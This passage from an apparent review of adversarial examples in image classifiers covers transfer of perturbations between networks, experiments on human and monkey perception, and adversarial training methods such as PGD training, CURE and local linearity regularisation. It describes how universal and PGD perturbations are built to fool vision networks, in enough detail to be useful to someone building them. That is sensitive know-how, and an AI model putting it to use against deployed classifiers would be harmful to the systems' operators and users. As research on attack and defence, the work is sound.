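| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between overlaps and pushes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

When ten classes share two dimensions, the overlaps between them predict very well which other scores an attack will disturb. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any movement in two dimensions determines the change in all ten scores. The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts.

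The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions do not have to overlap. This made attacks impossible in the artificial task but made almost no difference here. Of the images the network originally classified correctly, about 20% were still classified correctly after the attack at the narrowest bottleneck and 15% at the widest. The researchers argue from these figures that vulnerability is not a side effect of a network's reduced capacity. The figures are also some evidence that overlap between class directions is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable to attack. Interference in earlier layers might be the main reason, but testing that would require knowing the features in those layers.

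A bottleneck can also form during training, even if the network wasn't designed to have one. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and superposition may be the main weakness in networks with little capacity but secondary elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern itself, whereas in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on the angles at which each network stores it.

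### One perturbation for many images and networks

If the overlaps between features depend on how a particular network stores them, people might barely notice a perturbation that exploits those overlaps, because nothing suggests that a brain stores the same features at the same angles. But by the same reasoning, a perturbation made for one network should have little effect on another, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many perturbations do transfer.

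Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a more extreme case, in which a single pattern fools a network on most images. Their method starts with a blank pattern and goes through training images one at a time. If the pattern does not yet change an image's label, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the result to stay within a size limit. It repeats this until the pattern fools the network on enough of the images.

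With each colour value changed by at most 10 of 255 steps, the finished patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a pattern built from just 500 photographs still worked on more than 30% of new ones, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The patterns also worked on networks other than the one they were made for:

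| Pattern made for | Labels changed: CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

The patterns transferred better between closely related designs. The VGG-19 pattern changed 73.5% of labels in VGG-16, a slightly smaller network of the same family. Processing the training images in a different order produced a nearly perpendicular pattern that worked about as well. Most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels, and the researchers guessed that these labels occupy large regions of pixel space. Later work studied the size of class regions.

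### What two networks might share

Explanations of transfer differ in what they take the networks to have in common, and so in when they expect transfer to fail.

| What the networks share | When transfer should fail |
| --- | --- |
| Decision boundaries in nearly the same place | The perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary, or the two kinds of classifier draw boundaries of different shapes |
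| Non-robust features learned from the data | The networks learned from different data or in different ways, or the attack exploits a quirk of one network |
| Patterns of interference between features | The data leave the arrangement of features to chance |

According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues held that different models learn similar functions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how similar the models' decision boundaries are. For images of handwritten digits, the researchers looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations, each with an ℓ2 length of at most 5, that would fool a fully connected network. They found an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these perturbations fooled the first network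 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 perturbations transferred.

They then measured the distance to the boundary along several kinds of direction. Along the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 therefore crosses both. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap was 0.63, still small enough for the perturbation to cross both boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in random directions, so the similarity is not specific to adversarial directions.

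Nearby boundaries only partly explain transfer, because they don't explain why separate networks would put their boundaries in the same place. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting an image along the difference between the two class averages fools several simple kinds of classifier. They also built a version of the digit dataset on which a linear classifier and a quadratic one were both accurate and vulnerable, but attacks did not transfer between them.

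Shared non-robust features would explain why the boundaries coincide. If two networks learn the same fragile pattern because it predicts the class, reversing that pattern in an image should fool both. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this account, since they fooled one network but rarely transferred, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly between networks that learned in different ways also fits. But the shared features can be visible to people. The perturbations that Menn and colleagues averaged over 270 networks transferred unusually well, and they contained the outlines of recognisable objects.

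The interference account attributes transfer to correlations in the data, which affect how networks arrange their features. In their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together are placed at right angles when there is room, while features that never occur together point in opposite directions. Stevinson and colleagues used their artificial task to test whether such correlations make attacks transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When each input had a partner that was active at the same time, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

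This result is clean because the researchers changed the correlations and transfer changed with them, but it applies only to the artificial task. For photographs, they showed that vision transformers trained separately on CIFAR-10 develop similar overlaps, with cats close to dogs, but they did not show that this similarity makes attacks transfer. The exception was when they started from a network already trained on millions of other images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then came close to 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied at random from one run to the next. If overlaps between classes govern transfer, attacks between such networks should often fail, which would be a good test on real images.

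### Recent tests on image classifiers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal geometries. If a network's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its last layer of activations, then transforming the activations by any invertible matrix and changing w to compensate leaves the output the same for every image. A perturbation of the image therefore affects both networks' outputs identically, but a perturbation added directly to the activations does not transfer. If the transformation is a random rotation in H dimensions, the typical effect on the second network is about 1/√H of the effect on the first, or 4% when H is 512.

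To test this, they trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the images fooled the other networks about as often as the one attacked, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the activations fooled the network attacked but mostly failed on the others, though those in the first layer occasionally worked. The experiment allowed larger perturbations than usual, so it provides little evidence about barely visible changes.

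Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks have the same best attack if the features of one are a rotated copy of the other's, since rotation preserves every angle. Gupta and colleagues proved that image perturbations also transfer perfectly under transformations that stretch the space and change the angles. Matching patterns of interference are therefore enough for transfer, but not required. Transfer depends on how the whole calculation, from pixels to scores, responds to the perturbation.

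*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary classifiers had almost no adversarial sensitivity in common, and PGD attacks transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers had consistently similar sensitivity, and attacks transferred more strongly between them, even across different designs. For these classifiers, plain PGD worked about as well as the strongest attack designed to transfer.

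PGD attacks transfer weakly between ordinary networks, unlike universal perturbations, probably because PGD can exploit quirks of one network and one image, whereas a universal pattern has to work on thousands of images. The stronger transfer between robust networks fits the shared-features account. If adversarial training removes each network's fragile quirks, the remaining weaknesses should lie in the patterns that all of them use. This stronger transfer is harder to explain by interference, because if adversarial training reduces interference, the networks should have less of it to share, unless training also makes their arrangements of features more alike.

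What makes an attack transfer may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated or altered pictures. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors shared a network design, while for another it depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. Similar designs may lead to similar local boundaries, and similar data to similar fragile features, but the study did not measure gradients or activations to test this. A detector that resists a transferred attack may therefore still be easy to fool with an attack built on a different network.

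## Whether people really are unaffected by adversarial perturbations

When researchers show people an adversarial example, they are testing transfer, because they built the perturbation with a network and not with the person who looks at it. The geometric hypothesis predicts that the perturbation will transfer badly. "Badly" could mean any of three things, and different experiments test each of them:

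- people cannot detect the change;
- the change does not bias their answer when they have to choose between options;
- the change does not alter what they see in the picture.

These can come apart, since a change that nobody notices might still sway a choice.

### Detecting the change

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of whether people can detect perturbations. Fifty people saw two pictures in a row, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether the two were identical. In half of the trials, one picture carried a perturbation. When the perturbation's ℓ2 length was 1, people answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were paying attention, since they were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures showed different scenes.

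A perturbation of that length is tiny, since even turning a single black pixel white has a length of √3, or about 1.73. A pilot experiment for *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) also found that a budget of ε = 5 was below the level at which people detect noise. The strong version of the hypothesis, that people cannot detect the change at all, therefore seems right for the smallest perturbations, at least at a glance, but many of the experiments on choices used larger ones.

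### Choices after a glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues made their perturbations visible, with changes of up to 32 steps per colour value, to improve the chance of an effect. They built each one to fool ten networks at once, and gave every network an extra layer that imitates how the eye blurs a scene away from the centre of gaze. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten bursts of high-contrast noise. The 38 participants had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right half the time.

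Any visible noise could cause mistakes in so short a time, so as a control the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This preserves its strength and texture but breaks its match with the objects. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people made more mistakes with the upright version than with the control: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

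In another condition, neither label people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 steps, and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the perturbation's target label more than half of the time, a bias that noise would not cause if it only degraded the picture.

The effect on people was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people for each pair of classes. They estimate that the upright perturbation raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on the two test networks.

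Haste explains some of this, but perhaps not all. When 50 other people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation, 13.5% compared with 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that a perturbation this large may hide parts of the animal that people need to see.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally did not change how an unhurried viewer would label the picture. They offered two explanations. The brain's many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, may correct the first impression. Alternatively, unhurried viewers may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations built with such networks do not exploit.

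### Small perturbations with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no colour value changed by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and left them on the screen until the person answered. Both copies showed the same object, so people could not choose between them by identifying it.

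In one version, 389 participants compared two perturbed copies of the same photograph. They might see an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. At the smallest perturbation size, 2 steps, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with this many people the difference is statistically reliable. A network not used to build the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

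If people guess whenever a perturbation has no effect on them, a score of 52% means that the perturbation determined their answer in about one trial in 25. By the same calculation, it determined the network's answer in about seven trials in ten. The comparison is reasonably fair because both were tested on perturbations built with other networks, although the tested network is more similar to those networks than a person is.

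In the omelette design, the researchers asked about the same pair of pictures in two ways, and people's preference changed with the question. A tendency to pick the cleaner or sharper copy would not alone explain this, because people would have picked that copy whether the question was about cats or trucks. A second version, with 396 participants, compared a perturbation with its mirror image. In a third, 389 people chose which of two perturbed cats was more like a cat. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the bias was 5 to 7 percentage points in the first two versions and 3 to 5 in the third, and it grew with size.

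People made few mistakes when they had to name a single perturbed picture, even at 16 steps. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices between the two copies were arbitrary. So a perturbation can bias a forced choice without changing what people see, and often without their knowing it had any effect.

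Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to statistical patterns in natural images that people and networks both use. They also asked 396 people which of two copies looked more like the target. One copy was made with a convolutional network and the other with a self-attention network, a design that can relate distant parts of a picture. People tended to choose the self-attention copy. The self-attention perturbations followed edges more closely, and people were slightly more likely to choose a copy when its perturbation contained stronger edges. This fits the object outlines that Menn and colleagues found by averaging many perturbations.

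### Guessing what the network answered

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to a strange picture. They ran eight online experiments, with 200 participants in each of the first seven and 400 in the last. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered. In every experiment, at least 81% of people agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

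That figure says little about how often they agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that with 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a person and the network gave the same answer:

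| Pictures | People analysed | Choice | Chance | Average agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns evolved to fool a network | 185 | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% |
| The same | 181 | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% |
| The same | 161 | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| The same, asking "What is this?" | 174 | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Coloured static | 167 | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% |
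| Altered handwritten digits | 164 | The nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 195 | Two labels | 50% | 73.5% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 368 | Two labels | 50% | 59.6% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but often only slightly. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

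Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues to eliminate labels, and ran five experiments with 200 participants each. One picture contains a bright orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. When people had to choose between the network's label and three random alternatives, they chose the network's label for such pictures 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the alternatives also suited the picture (for the orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), they chose it 28.5% of the time.

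The choice of pictures mattered just as much. For the same ten labels, agreement was well above chance on the pictures that other people had judged most like the label, and below chance on those judged least like it. With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with ImageNet networks on 26% of pictures, but hardly more often than chance with networks trained on handwritten digits. The researchers also made new pictures of static, each of which a network classified with over 99% confidence. When people had to pick which of three pictures matched a label, they did no better than guessing on any of the new pictures.

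In the last experiment, at least nine of ten networks agreed on the label for each picture. If people share whatever makes attacks transfer between networks, they should have chosen that label often. When offered suitable alternative labels, they chose the networks' label less often than chance.

Most of these pictures are not perturbed photographs, so they test only indirectly whether people are unaffected by perturbations. They are closer to the samples that Salvatore and colleagues drew from class regions, and the results for the new static images support the claim that networks confidently label pictures in which people find nothing. The altered digits are closest to an ordinary attack. People's agreement with the network on them was 16%, against 11% expected by chance, even though the attack could change up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon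 in the famous perturbed panda image, even in a forced choice.

They suggested that the reason might be eyesight rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. The eye cannot resolve such faint detail, and some perturbations are too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a single method produced both pictures that people could match to a label and pictures they could not, and that many attacks use changes anyone can see. That is a good answer for the evolved patterns, which are visible, but limited eyesight remains a plausible part of the explanation for a panda picture with invisible noise added.

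Zhou and Firestone also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, whereas a classifier's output does not separate the two. Much of the agreement in their experiments, and perhaps the omelette result as well, may concern only the looser kind of resemblance.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

The largest effects on people come from perturbations built with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested these alongside perturbations built with standard networks. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and asked 119 people to choose among nine categories of animal, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

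With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on people, but those from a robust network stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time. The disruption was similar for display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it.

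Here the perturbation does change what people see. The researchers call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes" and argue that people are less stable than previously assumed. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted equally, a far smaller gap than the one between people and standard networks.

But a budget of 30 is large by the usual standards. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 20 steps, which is more than the largest perturbation in the omelette experiment. The usual ℓ∞ budget for robust ImageNet networks, 4/255, allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the wormhole experiments, had noted that with a budget above 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object. A budget of 30 is also nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet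 photographs.

Length alone does not explain the result. When Gaziv and colleagues blended in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on length, people did not choose that animal more often. Perturbations made with the best robust network began to shift people's answers measurably towards the target at a length of about 9, or 6 steps per colour value. When the starting image was pure noise, perturbations of length 30 led people to name the target 70% of the time, although the pictures were unconvincing for some animals.

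It is debatable whether these people were fooled, because if most viewers see a bird in a picture that began as a photograph of a dog, "bird" may well be the right answer. The comparison between the two sources of perturbation is more informative for the geometric hypothesis. It shows that people, like networks, respond far more to perturbations in some directions than to equally large ones in others, but the directions that a standard network is most sensitive to are not the ones that affect people.

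### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

A perturbation might affect people's visual systems without changing their answers, which show only the end of a long process. Guo and colleagues looked for such effects in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They showed the monkey each picture for 100 milliseconds and recorded the activity of neurons at 21 sites, each around one electrode.

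They could not calculate how each pixel affects a neuron, so they built a model and improved it as they went:

1. They took a robust network and gave it one output for each site, with random weights to begin with.
2. They used PGD to find perturbations that changed the model's output for a site as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures and recorded the real responses.
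4. They trained the model to predict those responses and repeated the process the next day with new photographs.

Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of perturbations of length 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided the change in each neuron's or unit's response by its normal variation from picture to picture. Units near the end of a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The method probably understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model while the attack on the networks used exact gradients.

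Perturbations with an average length of 4 could make a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to pictures from its favourite one. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. The perturbed pictures usually did not look at all like the favourite category. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes finer control, using perturbations that its researchers found nearly imperceptible. These pushed the activity of chosen groups of neurons in chosen directions and typically left the other recorded sites almost unchanged. The experiments testing this control used three animals.

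Guo and colleagues saw a paradox here, because primate vision seems robust but its neurons are fragile. Either primates are less robust than they seem, or some later stage corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. If the monkey still recognised the dog, which they assume and Guo and colleagues did not test, then no single neuron's response determines which object the monkey sees. The brain presumably identifies the object from the activity of many neurons, so recognition can be robust even if individual neurons are not.

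The reply seems right about recognition, and the finding that neighbouring sites hardly change supports it. But the recordings still rule out one simple account of why people fail to notice adversarial perturbations, that the eye and early visual areas filter all of them out. Perturbations with a length of 1, which people could not detect at a glance, changed the activity of neurons deep in the monkey's visual system. (This compares people's answers with a monkey's neurons, so it assumes that the two species are similar in this respect.)

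### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

If robust networks share some of people's sensitivities, they might also place category boundaries where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two networks give different answers. In earlier work by Golan and colleagues, people's answers tended to match those of a robust network rather than an ordinary one. But when two robust networks disagreed, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers provided little information.

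Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching only among the pictures that BigGAN, an image-generating network, can produce. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator until one classifier was confident of one label, such as "lion", and another of a different label, such as "race car". They did this for every pairing of four robust ImageNet classifiers and collected 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two labels with no time limit, so that ten people judged each picture.

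| | Agreement with a person's choice |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people who judged the picture | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four figures in the table average exactly 50%, as the design guarantees. Whenever two networks give opposite answers to a two-way choice, a person must agree with exactly one of them. The average would therefore be 50% however similar the networks were to people, so it isn't evidence that the networks were guessing.

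The design can detect whether one network matches people much better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored about 86%. No network came close to that score with real people, so the result shows that none of the four is much more like people than the others, but not how far all four are from people. The same limit applies to the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

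Networks that played no part in making the pictures are better evidence, because nothing fixes their average in advance. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 pictures. These agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 73.2% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not tend to agree more with people.

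So robust networks often classify these pictures as people do, but they differ from people more than people differ from one another. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected these pictures to make robust networks disagree. The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, which suggests that their borders are different from one another's as well as from people's. Since these pictures are not small perturbations of photographs, the experiment concerns where the borders lie in general, not how close they come to a given image.

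### Why nobody can run a gradient attack on a person

All these experiments give people an advantage, because an attacker can use a network's gradients to tailor a perturbation to that network but cannot do the same for a brain. Nobody has the brain's equivalent of a network's weights, and a brain does not output a differentiable score.

One could try to estimate the gradient by changing each of a picture's 150,528 colour values in turn and recording how a person's choices shift. Suppose, very generously, that each change moved the person's choices from 50% to 52%. Measuring that shift to within about one percentage point takes some 2,500 trials, so a single gradient would take about 376 million trials. At one trial per second without breaks, that is 12 years, and Gaziv and colleagues used at least 200 gradient steps for each picture. The person would also be learning, tiring and moving their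 eyes during the trials.

Searches that need no gradients are closer to feasible with people. Reznik and colleagues used one that tries at most 11,000 pictures per run, because it adjusts 130 numbers instead of 150,528. But it needs a precise probability for each picture, and a person gives only a single answer. Guo and colleagues fitted a model to neurons' responses and then attacked the model. They propose a similar experiment with people's choices, which might also work, but it would find only the weaknesses that the model shares with the person.

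Experiments on people therefore set a lower limit on their vulnerability. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2015 suggestion by Kriegeskorte that each visual system, including biological ones, may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can design perturbations for a particular observer. This uncertainty weakens the common argument that human vision proves robust classification is possible, because the only perturbations people have been shown to resist were designed to fool networks. It does not affect the second claim of the geometric hypothesis, which concerns those same perturbations.

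### None, weak or different

Adversarial perturbations can affect people's forced choices, where a change of 2 steps per colour value was enough to produce a bias. "Not perceived by humans" therefore cannot mean that the perturbations have no effect on people. However, people do not detect the very smallest changes, and perturbations from standard networks do not affect how they name the object.

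The effect is weak (52% against 85.3%). But if people responded to the same directions as networks, only less strongly, a perturbation that had a larger effect on a network would also have a larger effect on a person, and any change large enough to alter a person's answer would also alter the network's.

The evidence goes against both predictions. At an equal budget, perturbations from standard networks severely disrupt those networks but barely affect people, while those from robust networks change what people see. In the experiments with pairs of pictures, people's bias correlated only weakly with a separate network's from picture to picture (0.13 to 0.29), although noise in people's answers must lower those figures. Some large changes also leave a network's answer unchanged. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures until they became coloured noise,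 but the attacked network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. The test on people gave a similar result, but it was only a pilot with five participants.

The borders between categories also seem to lie in different places for people and classifiers. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures that range from a duck to a rabbit. Eight classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier along the range than people did, and most switched more abruptly. A range from elephant to rabbit gave a similar but smaller difference.

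The best reading is that a typical adversarial perturbation lies mostly along directions that matter to the network and hardly at all to people, with a small part along directions that matter to both. This supports the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which people may notice some speckling in a picture of a panda but still see a panda. Limited eyesight may account for part of the difference, but it cannot explain why people ignore one perturbation but see a different animal after another that is no larger.

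## What happens when the geometry is changed by training

The perturbations that made people see a different animal came from adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training evidently changes which directions a network responds to. It also moves the decision boundary away from the images and flattens it, lowers the dimension of class regions, and sometimes reduces superposition. Because these changes occur together, comparing networks with and without the training cannot show which change makes them harder to fool, and experiments that deliberately alter one property give better evidence.

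Training could improve robustness by changing the properties that determine an image's distance to the boundary, such as how steeply the network's error rises around the image and how sharply the error curves. Saying that training works by moving the boundary away only restates the result, because robust accuracy already reflects how many images lie beyond an attacker's reach.

### Training on the worst image within the budget

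Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average error L on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image x with the worst version of it that an attacker could make. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. In practice the two alternate:

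1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Use PGD to raise the network's error on each image. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the error on the perturbed images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Repeat with a new batch and new perturbations, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the new weights.

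Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, moving the weights in the direction that lowers the error at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case error. Networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case error still fell steadily during training. The researchers also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly the same error, so a single run probably comes close to the highest error that a gradient-based search can find.

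The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained on one-step perturbations at the full budget learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain the need for a larger network with the example of two sets of points that a straight line can separate. If each point grows into a box of half-width ε, the boundary may have to be much more complicated to pass between the boxes. This is compatible with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured, since a boundary can be nearly flat close to each image and still wind between the images.

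Their wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

### Flattening the error surface

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) asked whether low curvature is the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product of something else. They studied the curvature of the network's error as the image changes. This differs from the curvature of the decision boundary, though an error surface with no curvature has a flat boundary.

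A short calculation shows why curvature could matter. Suppose the error has to rise by c before the label changes, its slope at the image is g, and its highest curvature is ν. If the steepest direction is also the most curved, the shortest perturbation has length

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

When g and c are both 1, the length is close to 1 for ν near zero, 0.73 for ν = 1, and 0.36 for ν = 10. For CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the steepest and most curved directions averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial images. For random directions, it was about 0.02.

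The researchers then tried to lower the curvature without adversarial training. Their method, CURE, penalises

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

the change in the slope of the error ℓ after a small step h in the direction z that a one-step attack would take. They applied it to ordinary trained networks for 20 more passes through the data. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a WideResNet. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%.

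They concluded that lower curvature causes the gain in robustness. The experiment is good evidence that lower curvature is more than a by-product, because the penalty does not train the network to label attacked images correctly. But the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images also fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, so the penalty changed more than curvature.

### Making the error more linear

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, started from a failure of adversarial training that used little computation. Training with only one or two PGD steps per image made the error surface so jagged that short attacks missed nearby adversarial examples. A stronger attack found them and reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, the surface was smoother and robust accuracy was about 46%.

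They measured the jaggedness by how far the error departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

γ = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

A perturbation δ can change the error by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, where the first term is the change that the slope predicts and γ is the departure from that prediction. γ was about 10 after training with one or two steps and about 0.1 after training with four or more. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both terms.

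On CIFAR-10, LLR reached 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training of the same network. It led only under an attack that tried every wrong label in turn. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training was slightly ahead, at 55.3% to 55.0%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. However, this test used only 1,000 images and the weaker attack. At four times the budget, both methods scored about 6%.

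They also penalised γ by itself, which comes closer to changing one geometric quantity:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Penalty on γ alone | 49.4% | 41.3% |
| Penalty on γ and the slope term | 51.1% | 47.0% |

A penalty on non-linearity alone therefore matched adversarial training. This result, like the flatter boundaries of robust networks, is hard to reconcile with the "too linear" explanation.

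However, the penalty on γ affects more than linearity. Qin and colleagues proved that, for the usual measure of error and up to an approximation, a small γ also forces the slope term to be small. This error is a curved function of the class scores, so it curves even when the scores change linearly. A network can make its error nearly linear around an image by making its scores barely change there. The definition of γ also includes the error on the perturbed image, ℓ(x + δ), so lowering γ is in part a direct form of adversarial training.

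### Whether the gains survived stronger attacks

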